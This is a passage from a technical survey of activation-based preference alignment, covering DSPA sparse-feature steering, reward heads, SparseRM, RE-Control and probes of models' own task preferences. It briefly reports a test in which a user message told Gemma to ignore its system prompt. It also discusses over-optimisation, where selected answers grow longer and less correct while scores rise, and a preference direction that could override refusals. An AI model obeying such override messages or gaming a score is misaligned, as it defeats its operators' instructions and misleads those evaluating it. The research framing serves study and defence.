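DSPA averages differences between chosen and rejected answers separately for different kinds of prompt, without training a vector or changing the model's weights. It uses one sparse autoencoder at an early-to-middle layer to describe the prompt and another at a later layer, where it makes the edits. In Gemma 2 9B, these are layers 9 and 39.

To describe each prompt in the preference data, DSPA computes the share of the prompt's tokens on which each early-layer feature is active. It marks a feature as present if this share is high compared with the same feature's share in other prompts. The mark g_i(x) is 1 if feature i is present in prompt x and 0 otherwise.

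**Building the map.** For each late-layer feature j, DSPA computes the same chosen-minus-rejected difference in token share as in the feature audit. Over N triples, the conditional-difference map is

A_ij = (1/N) Σ g_i(x) [share_j(chosen) − share_j(rejected)]

Suppose a prompt feature for recipe requests appears in 5% of prompts. If, for those prompts, a late-layer feature for polite openings is active on an average of 10% of tokens in chosen answers and 16% in rejected ones, the entry for this pair of features is 0.05 × (0.10 − 0.16), or −0.003. Wedgwood and colleagues set the smallest entries to zero, leaving about 0.2% of all entries nonzero.

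**Selecting features.** Given a new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 early-layer features that are active on the largest share of the prompt's tokens and adds up their rows of the map. The sum gives each late-layer feature one score, and the 16 features with the lowest scores are most associated with rejected answers to such prompts.

At each token, DSPA lowers whichever of those 16 features are active by 0.2 times the largest feature activation on that token, stopping at zero. If the largest activation is 40, the reduction is up to 8, so a selected feature at 10 falls to 2 and one at 5 falls to 0. DSPA then subtracts each feature's vector from the residual stream, scaled by how much that feature fell. The edit therefore depends on the current token as well as the prompt.

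Strengthening features linked to chosen answers worked worse than suppressing features linked to rejected ones. Doing both helped Gemma 2 9B at some layers, but strong edits lowered scores sharply because nothing limits how much a feature can be strengthened.

The map has a similar weakness to the averages discussed earlier. If recipe requests and requests for short answers often occur together, the row for each will include differences due to the other. Wedgwood and colleagues tried correcting for this overlap and for the covariance of the late-layer features, but the corrections did not improve MT-Bench scores, either separately or together.

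### DSPA against a dense direction and DPO

Wedgwood and colleagues tested DSPA on two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning all three on answers from HH-RLHF. They compared it with DPO, a written prompt, a fixed set of sparse features and a dense direction built from the same chosen and rejected answers. The settings for the dense baseline list 16 directions, so it may not be a single average. Every method that used preference data had the full UltraFeedback set.

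| Method | MT-Bench: Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval: Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 | 17.54 | 21.12 | 13.47 |
| Written prompt | 3.84 | 4.60 | 3.88 | 15.28 | 22.51 | 11.74 |
| Fixed sparse features | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.24 | 9.33 | 13.56 | 8.58 |
| Dense direction | 4.32 | 4.36 | 4.48 | 16.94 | 18.88 | 12.95 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 | 19.30 | 20.00 | 17.83 |
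| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 | 15.82 | 17.39 | 24.60 |

On MT-Bench, DSPA scores about the same as DPO for both Gemma models but clearly lower for Qwen. For Gemma 2B, the dense direction scores nearly as well as either. A difference of 0.1 means little here, since the dense direction's score for Gemma 9B rose from 4.36 to 4.47 with only 250 triples instead of about 61,000.

The AlpacaEval results are less favourable. The dense direction scored below the starting model in all three cases, and DSPA did so for Gemma 9B. DPO, which had limited tuning, lowered the score for both Gemma models, and Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could have improved its results.

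The MT-Bench scores may also make DSPA look better than it is. Wedgwood and colleagues used MT-Bench itself, with a different judge, to compare layers, numbers of features and edit strengths for the Gemma models. They also applied the dense direction at the late layer that worked well for DSPA, although middle layers are often better for dense steering. The Qwen results are more convincing evidence that DSPA beats the starting model, because DSPA improved scores on both benchmarks and the paper reports no such search for Qwen.

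All these scores come from AI judges, GPT-4o for MT-Bench and Llama 3 70B for AlpacaEval. Human raters might see a smaller improvement, or none, because such judges give certain styles higher scores and DSPA's edits act mostly on discourse features.

It's also unclear how much the prompt-dependent selection contributes. Wedgwood and colleagues take the poor results of the fixed set of sparse features as evidence for choosing features by prompt, but that baseline also used a different strength setting (0.5, against 0.2 for DSPA). DSPA's selection may not vary much between prompts, because features active on most tokens of any prompt will often be among the 32. A cleaner test would suppress the same 16 features for every prompt, with DSPA's usual editing rule.

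With 250 triples, DSPA kept most of its MT-Bench gains on Gemma 9B (4.82) and Qwen (4.69), and it beat RAHF, DPO and the dense direction on both. This advantage of a prompt-dependent edit with little data didn't extend to the smallest model, Gemma 2B, where DSPA scored 3.95, compared with 3.97 for the dense direction and 3.91 for the starting model.

### Cost, data and when to use each

A written instruction is the easiest alternative and should be tried first. Prompts beat the trained vectors on the larger AxBench models, although Wedgwood and colleagues' prompt helped only Gemma 9B. Vectors have a clearer advantage when users try to override the instruction. Wu and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to avoid certain behaviours, such as using emojis, and then used the user's message to instruct it to ignore the system prompt. The suppression score, again out of 2, was 0.28 with the instruction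 before the user's message and 0.73 with a RePS vector.

For personal preferences, combining feature suppression with example answers in the prompt may work better than using either alone. In a small experiment with 40 test prompts, Wedgwood and colleagues scored answers against different users' style preferences. The average score was 2.40 for the unmodified model, 2.54 with the five most useful features suppressed, and 2.88 with five example answers in the prompt. It was 3.17 when they used the examples and also suppressed every feature they expected to help.

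DSPA's main advantage over a dense vector is its record of edits. For example, while Gemma 9B wrote a travel post about Hawaii, the log recorded which token activated a feature labelled as polite opening phrases, and how strongly. The log doesn't prove that suppressing the feature caused the change in wording, but a dense vector provides nothing as specific to check.

The compute figures below come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough ordering. DSPA's figure covers only the map. Its sparse autoencoders may also need fine-tuning, which raised Gemma 9B's score from 3.04 to 3.48 on a cheaper version of MT-Bench.

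| Method | Cost | Preference data | What an auditor can inspect | When it is worth using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Forward passes only; about 25 seconds for Llama 8B with PaLRS, before tuning the strength | 100 to several hundred pairs | One vector, which can be compared with named directions | As the first method to try, and as the baseline for the others |
| Trained vector (BiPO, RePS) | 5 to 8 minutes per concept for RePS, after a search for settings | 72 pairs per concept for RePS; about 300 to 700 examples for most BiPO behaviours | One vector, easy to remove or reverse | For a named behaviour that an average barely changes |
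| RAHF | Nearly 9 hours on one H200 for Gemma 9B | Tested with 250 triples | Changed weights, with no direct record of what they do | Rarely, unless data are scarce and a test shows that it beats DPO without harming other abilities |
| DSPA | 46 minutes on one H200 for Gemma 9B, plus the autoencoders | 250 triples were enough for the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models | The features edited at each token, with approximate labels | When good autoencoders exist and someone needs a log of the edits |
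| DPO | Nearly 12 hours on four L40S processors for Qwen3-8B | About 61,000 triples for its best result here | Changed weights, with no direct record of what they do | When there is plenty of data and answer quality matters more than inspecting or reversing the change |

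## Reading a reward or a value from activations

A chosen-minus-rejected direction can also score answers that already exist. The researcher runs the model over a prompt x and an answer y, takes the activation h(x, y) at the layer and token position used to build the direction v, and computes

s(x, y) = v · h(x, y)

The predicted winner between two answers to the same prompt is the one with the higher score. A linear reward head works the same way, with its trained weights in place of v. Both methods need only one pass of the model over each answer, so they take little compute when used to filter training data, choose among several drafts or supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

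### Why scores don't compare across prompts

The part of an activation that depends only on the prompt cancels when we subtract the scores of two answers to the same prompt, but it stays in each individual score. Suppose two answers about cooking rice score 7.1 and 6.4, and two answers about tax score 2.3 and 1.9. If the rice prompt contributes 6 and the tax prompt contributes 1, the answers contribute 1.1 and 0.4 for rice, and 1.3 and 0.9 for tax. The first tax answer is then the best of the four, even though both rice answers have much higher scores.

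Training a head on preference pairs doesn't solve this, because the Bradley-Terry loss ignores any constant added to all the scores for a prompt. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, sets of candidates or training checkpoints. A filter with a cutoff of 5 would keep both rice answers and discard both tax answers. Subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt removes the constant, but the result only ranks an answer against that group. If every answer in the group is bad, the best of them still gets a positive score.

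### Testing a score

The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher. Guessing gives 50%, and an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Two very different vectors can score the same on this measure. In the earlier worked example, the mean difference points mostly along length and the logistic fit mostly along correctness, but both give each attribute a positive weight. Each pair differs in only one attribute, so both vectors score the longer answer higher in 80 pairs and the correct answer higher in the other 20. They are right in the same 56 + 18 = 74 pairs out of 100. They would disagree only on pairs with a longer wrong answer and a shorter correct one, which the dataset doesn't contain.

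Accuracy on pairs of similar length shows how well the score works without help from length. The baseline for the full set is the accuracy of always picking the longer answer. A direction that gets 68% on all pairs, where picking the longer answer gets 66%, but only 53% on length-matched pairs is mostly measuring length. In the worked example, though, both vectors get 90% on the length-matched pairs, so this test can't separate them either. Separating them takes pairs in which the attributes conflict, such as the polished wrong answers and plain correct ones suggested earlier.

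A further check is accuracy on another dataset, with the earlier caveat about annotators' different tastes.

Best-of-n selection is closer to how people use a score. A model writes n answers to each prompt, and an independent judge compares the highest-scoring answer with a random choice from the same n. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a careful version of this test for linear heads on a frozen Gemma 2 model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and every head was used to select from the same eight. Two larger reward models then judged the selected answers. These judges were also trained on preference data, so they could share a head's bias toward long answers.

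### Linear heads on frozen models

Li and colleagues trained a linear head on a frozen vision-language model, using no human preference labels. The chosen answer was a caption from the web, and the rejected one was usually an edited version of it. Changing "red fence" to "blue fence", for example, changes one fact but not the author, style or length. The head averages the activations over the answer's tokens and has only 2,048 weights in the smallest model.

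The choice of layer mattered most. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the best layer gave 5.8 points more accuracy than the last one, and in all the models tested the best layer was 4 to 12 layers below the top. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the head reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a set of labelled answer pairs about images, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The head doesn't have to generate text, but on another benchmark it was less accurate than the same model's written verdicts, at 59.9% compared with 64.6%.

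The head's scores correlated with response length, even though two thirds of the training pairs matched exactly in length. On a benchmark category for safety and bias, the head scored 99.8% in the 2-billion-parameter model and 18.7% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues attribute both results to length, because the correlation ran in opposite directions in the two models. The 99.8% alone is therefore not good evidence that the head can judge safety.

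They also produced a real example of two heads with nearly the same score. They sorted the edited captions by how easily CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the edit. They then trained one head on the quarter with the most detectable edits and another on the quarter with the least detectable. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the benchmark used for development. On VL-RewardBench, one was 6.4 points better at spotting hallucinations, and the other was 6.6 points better on reasoning.

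Benchmark accuracy also did not predict success in best-of-n selection. On a set of hard questions where the model's most common answer was often wrong, picking with the 2-billion-parameter head beat majority voting by 10.8 points. The 8-billion-parameter head, which has the higher VL-RewardBench score, beat it by 7.2. A training-free judge that used only the answer's log-likelihood gained 9.2, so the trained heads had no clear advantage over it.

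For text, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to grade science answers. The macro-F1 score (F1 averaged over the classes) rose from 0.767 with 50 training questions to 0.805 with 100 and 0.834 with 1,000, so most of the gain came from the first few hundred questions. Reading the last token worked much better than averaging over tokens, which scored only 0.761 with 1,000 questions.

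*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) trains probes on the top layer of a full reward model, one for each dimension of preference, to see which dimensions the model encodes. The ordinary pairwise measure, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, had a correlation of only 0.34 with the win rate of language models trained on the reward models' scores. Averaging it with the probes' accuracy raised the correlation to 0.90. This supports testing a score on several named properties as well as on overall preference.

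### SparseRM

*SparseRM* replaces the single direction with 256 directions from a sparse autoencoder and a small network that combines them. It builds the score in four steps:

1. Run the language model on each prompt with its chosen answer and again with its rejected answer, and take the last token's activation at one layer.
2. Pass these activations through the autoencoder. For each sparse feature, subtract the share of rejected answers in which it is active from the share of chosen answers in which it is active.
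3. Keep the 128 features that lean most towards chosen answers and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones. Each has a vector in activation space, and the dot products of an answer's activation with these 256 vectors become its description.
4. Train a network with one hidden layer of 512 units to turn the description into a score. The loss is max(0, γ − [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]), so a pair stops contributing once the chosen answer leads by γ.

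The network has 256 × 512 + 512 weights and 513 biases, or about 0.13 million parameters. The reward models it was compared with trained 39 to 108 million parameters, even though they used low-rank adapters and left most of the language model unchanged. The saving applies only to training, because scoring an answer still requires running Gemma 2 9B up to layer 31 of its 42.

SparseRM had the highest accuracy of the five reward models on TruthfulQA. On two safety datasets, it beat most of the others and did about as well as GRAM, a reward model that generates its judgments. Training used 1,000 labelled examples for each safety dataset and a similar number for TruthfulQA. The next table shows how much the choice of directions contributed to these results.

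| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products with the 256 selected vectors | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Dot products with random vectors | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The features' own activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random vectors came within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones. This can happen because a few hundred random dot products preserve much of the information in an activation, and the network can learn which combinations matter. The high accuracy therefore mostly shows that these answers are easy to tell apart using Gemma's activations, and isn't strong evidence that the selected features are what makes an answer "preferred".

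The paper argues that sparse features generalize better to new text than full activations do. Gemma wrote pairs of answers, one intended to be better, and SparseRM discarded the pairs in which that answer scored lower. DPO on the remaining pairs gave 79.9% accuracy on SafeRLHF, compared with 78.1% without filtering and 78.7% when a network reading the whole activation did the filtering. On the other two datasets, SparseRM beat that network by 0.9 and 0.3 points. With a test set of about 1,000 pairs, gaps this small could be due to chance. The paper also reports that generated and training answers have a higher cosine similarity in the sparse description than in the full activation. But cos
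ine similarities from two different spaces aren't directly comparable, because a few large values common to every answer can raise the similarity in one of them.

### Editing the answer while the model writes it

Guiding a model partway through an answer requires a value function rather than a score for finished answers. A value function estimates, from a partial answer, the reward the finished one will get. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024), Kong, Wang and colleagues introduced RE-Control, which trains a value function on hidden states and uses it to guide generation.

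They sampled answers to each training prompt and scored the finished text with an existing reward model. A network V of two or three layers then learned to predict the reward from the last layer's state at each token. If s_t is the state at token t, the target for V(s_t) is

- the reward r, if the answer ends at t
- V(s_{t+1}), the network's own estimate one token later, if it doesn't

Information about the reward thus spreads backwards from the end of the answer. During generation, the method starts with an edit u = 0 and repeats

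u ← u + α ∇V(s_t + u)

for a fixed number of steps before the model chooses its next token. Each step moves the state in the direction that raises the estimated reward fastest.

If V were linear, say V(s) = w · s + b, its gradient would be w everywhere, and n steps would add nαw to every state, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. RE-Control differs only because V is nonlinear, so the edit can change with the state.

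The difference seems to help. With Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, the win rate was 57.6% without edits, 64.3% with a fixed vector and 75.6% with RE-Control. Across four combinations of model and dataset, RE-Control beat the fixed vector by 5 to 14 points. Generation for the Vicuna test took 0.85 hours instead of 0.60, while two methods that used a separate scorer to guide token choice took 32 and 47 hours. The amount of training data is a larger drawback. According to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts from one dataset to train the value function.

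RE-Control learns from the reward of one answer at a time. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, published at ACL 2026, added two losses that use preference pairs:

margin: −log σ( V(chosen) − V(rejected) )

regulariser: ( V(generated) − V(chosen) )²

Each V is the value at an answer's last token. The margin loss is again the Bradley-Terry loss. The regulariser keeps the value of the model's own answer close to the value of the chosen answer, which is meant to stop the margin loss from stretching the scores too far.

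Three AI judges compared the results with the human-preferred answers on 1,000 prompts per dataset. The table averages their win rates.

| Dataset and model | RE-Control | Margin loss added | Margin and regulariser added | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 62.3% | 63.3% | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| SHP, Hermes-3 8B | 71.8% | 72.5% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 80.2% | 78.5% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
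| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3 8B | 80.9% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 80.4% |

Training on pairs with both losses raised the win rate by 1.4 points on average. Much of that increase comes from a single judge in the first row, and the median gain over the 12 combinations of judge, model and dataset is about half a point. Ashrafi and colleagues mark nearly all of these gains as statistically significant, including three of 0.2 points. A gain of 0.2 points amounts to two prompts in 1,000, which can't be significant in a comparison of wins and losses.

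The margin loss alone gained less than 0.1 points on average, with six of the 12 comparisons improving and six getting worse. Pairs therefore helped only when combined with the regulariser, which alone did no better than RE-Control in the one setting with a reported result. The method also raised the average reward, but this was measured with UltraRM, the same reward model used to train the value function. Results on new datasets are more encouraging, with gains of about 2 points in each of three transfer tests.

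### Optimising against the score

Choosing, editing or training answers to get a high score favours everything that raises the score, in proportion to its weight in the direction. The mean difference from the worked example adds 0.96 points for each unit of length and 0.32 for each unit of correctness. Suppose a model writes n answers whose length and correctness each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and we keep the answer with the highest score. The table gives the average change in the kept answer, in standard deviations. In the last two columns, longer answers tend to be less correct, with a correlation of −0.5.

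| Answers to choose from | Length, if unrelated | Correctness, if unrelated | Length, if opposed | Correctness, if opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.98 | +0.33 | +0.97 | −0.19 |
| 16 | +1.68 | +0.56 | +1.67 | −0.33 |
| 64 | +2.22 | +0.74 | +2.21 | −0.44 |

When correctness and length are unrelated, selection makes answers slightly more correct and much longer. When they are opposed, choosing from more answers makes the selected one less correct even as its score keeps rising. Selection leaves average correctness unchanged at a correlation of −0.32/0.96, or −1/3. The logistic weights, which tied with the mean difference on pairwise accuracy, would raise correctness by about 1.7 standard deviations when choosing from 16 answers in the opposed case.

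When selecting an answer, the relevant correlation between length and quality is the one among the candidates, which can differ from the one in the preference data. For example, longer answers in a set from many writers may be better because careful writers explain more, while the longest of 16 drafts from one model may just ramble.

Li and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained a head to prefer human captions to the model's own captions of the same images. The two sets of captions differed in length and style as well as accuracy. The head scored 36% on a preference benchmark, well below chance, and in every best-of-n test it picked captions with more hallucinations. Preference data carries the same risk when one model wrote the chosen answers and another wrote the rejected ones.

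Steering by adding αv to an activation raises its score by α|v|² even if the text gets no better, so the higher score is not evidence that steering worked. Testing that requires running the finished text through the unmodified model, and preferably also giving it to a judge that was not used to build the direction. Because the score is linear, it also keeps rising without limit as the activation moves along v, even in regions where the model can no longer write coherent text.

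The usual precaution is to limit the optimisation. Kong and colleagues' objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the edit, but in practice they replace this penalty with a small number of small steps. Ashrafi and colleagues blame over-optimisation for the margin loss's poorer results on HH-RLHF. For their full method, rewards peaked at a step size of 0.5 and 100 steps, and fell when either was increased.

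Another remedy is to retrain the scoring head on the kind of answers it will choose between. Li and colleagues sampled the model's own outputs, used automatic checks to sort right from wrong, and trained the head on 3,462 such pairs. Picking captions with this head cut the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points compared with the model's default captions, while the earlier heads had brought no improvement. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two earlier heads, so ranking the three by that benchmark would have put the most useful one last. The same check was used to label the captions and measure the improvement, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

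### The model's own preferences

The scores so far predict what annotators or a reward model would favour. A language model also makes its own choices, which can enter preference data when it does the labelling. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied a judge's preference for its own text. Llama 3.1 8B chose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's, and three other models' verdicts served as the reference for which choices were right. A steering vector built from averaged activations reversed 97% of the choices in which Llama had wrongly favoured itself. It also reversed 87% to 93% of those in which Llama had rightly favoured itself, but only 20% to 23% of its correct choices of GPT-3.5's summaries. A vector that simply made Llama pick the other model's summary would produce much the same pattern, so this one can't have isolated the bias.

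Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction behind a model's choices between tasks. They showed Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one it carried out. From many choices among 6,000 tasks, they estimated a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the model picks that task. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the user's message. The predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 on new tasks, and at 0.83 when the topic was also new.

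These utilities compare different prompts, a comparison that annotators' pairs leave undetermined. A high value means that the model tends to take on the task. The training data contains no information about the quality of its answer.

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, on 150 pairs. At 6% of the average activation length, the model chose the task with the direction added about 99% of the time, and chose that same task about 1% of the time when the signs were reversed. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The effect was strongest at layer 23, well below layer 32, where the probe generalised best. They chose the layer on a separate set of 50 pairs, though a quarter of the test pairs shared a task with that set. This overlap doesn't explain an effect this large. However,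 the effect didn't appear in Qwen 3.5 122B, where the probe predicted choices even better.

Instructions to play a different character changed how tasks scored along the direction. With the default assistant character, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than matched harmless ones, but when a prompt told the model to be evil, they scored 1.15 higher. A probe trained on the same utilities, but using a separate text-embedding model, still scored harmful tasks lower, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal.

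The direction fitted to the default assistant could also steer other characters. Across six of them, it raised the average chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95%. It was much weaker at predicting their preferences. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, and the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. That is better than assuming the two share preferences, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The probe didn't transfer at all between Qwen's default assistant and a version trained to be sadistic. Anyone monitoring a model with such a direction therefore can't assume that a high score means the same thing when the character changes.

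Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular probes that predicted the choices, and they don't claim that theirs is the only preference direction. The probe they used also separated true statements from false ones and could override refusals.

### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something closer to a value function in RE-Control's sense, an internal estimate of whether the current attempt will succeed. They did this without training a network. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and a user replies only +1 or −1. At some point the assistant works out the rule. In the next paragraph it rewrites, they subtracted the average activation before the word or mark that satisfies the rule from the average after it. The value axis is the mean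 of these differences over all conversations.

In Qwen3-8B, the axis separated the two parts of a paragraph for 25 new criteria, with an AUROC above 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This alone is weak evidence, because the "after" tokens always come later in the text and the axis could encode position. Other tests don't have this problem. Correct code scored higher than buggy code. On competition mathematics, the score dropped when the model began to correct itself, and steering upwards made the model correct itself less often.

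Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to choose one particular word from a list of four or five. The copies chose their word 88% of the time on new lists, up from 27%. The preferred word scored highest on the value axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, and this share rose for 44 of the 50 words. Training had no explicit term for value, so the increase seems to be a side effect of DPO. But the copies chose their word far more often than it scored highest on the axis, so much of their preference must come from something else.

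The word's position also mattered. In ten of the models, the preferred word's share of top scores rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the assistant's answer, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it was in the user's list. Raising a word's value in the user's list also didn't make the original model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the assistant's confidence in what it is doing, not how attractive an option is. Alternatively, the axis may partly reflect how expected a word is. That would produce the same contrast, because DPO makes the preferred word more likely in the assistant's text but doesn't train the model to predict the user's text.

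A different axis, the "boundary" axis, behaved more like a measure of attractiveness. It was built by comparing the paragraph in which the assistant first meets the criterion with the next paragraph, written after the user has approved. DPO raised the preferred word's rank on this axis in both positions. Adding the axis to a word in the user's list raised the original model's chance of choosing that word from 37.7% to 44.1%.

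The learned preference also affected unrelated work. When Jiang and colleagues asked the trained models to use the preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they do when steered up the value axis. Control words did not have this effect.

### Comparing these vectors with the chosen-minus-rejected direction

| Vector | What the data contrast | Source of the label | Where the activation is read |
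|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen-minus-rejected direction | Two answers to one prompt | Annotator, AI judge or automatic check | In the answer or just after it |
| Task-preference vector (Gilg and colleagues) | Tasks the model picks more or less often | The model's own choices | At the end of the user's message |
| Value axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Text before and after an answer meets a known criterion | Simulated feedback | In the assistant's text |

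Neither paper's main text compares its vector with a chosen-minus-rejected direction, so it is unclear how similar the three are. The word experiment would be a good place to start making this comparison because the preference is known. For each trained model, the dot product of the value axis with the chosen-minus-rejected direction is the average gap in value between chosen and rejected words. The rise from 21% to 36.2% suggests that this gap grows during DPO, but a ranking doesn't show how much it grows or how much of the chosen-minus-rejected direction the value axis accounts for.

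With ordinary preference data, a researcher could use all three vectors, at the same layer, to score both answers in each held-out pair. The task-preference vector can be included because Gilg and colleagues found that it also works on the assistant's tokens. If it scores the chosen answer higher in well over half the pairs, even when the two answers are equally long, the model's own preferences overlap with the annotators' in that dataset. The pairs on which the vectors disagree would be worth reading because they show where those preferences differ.
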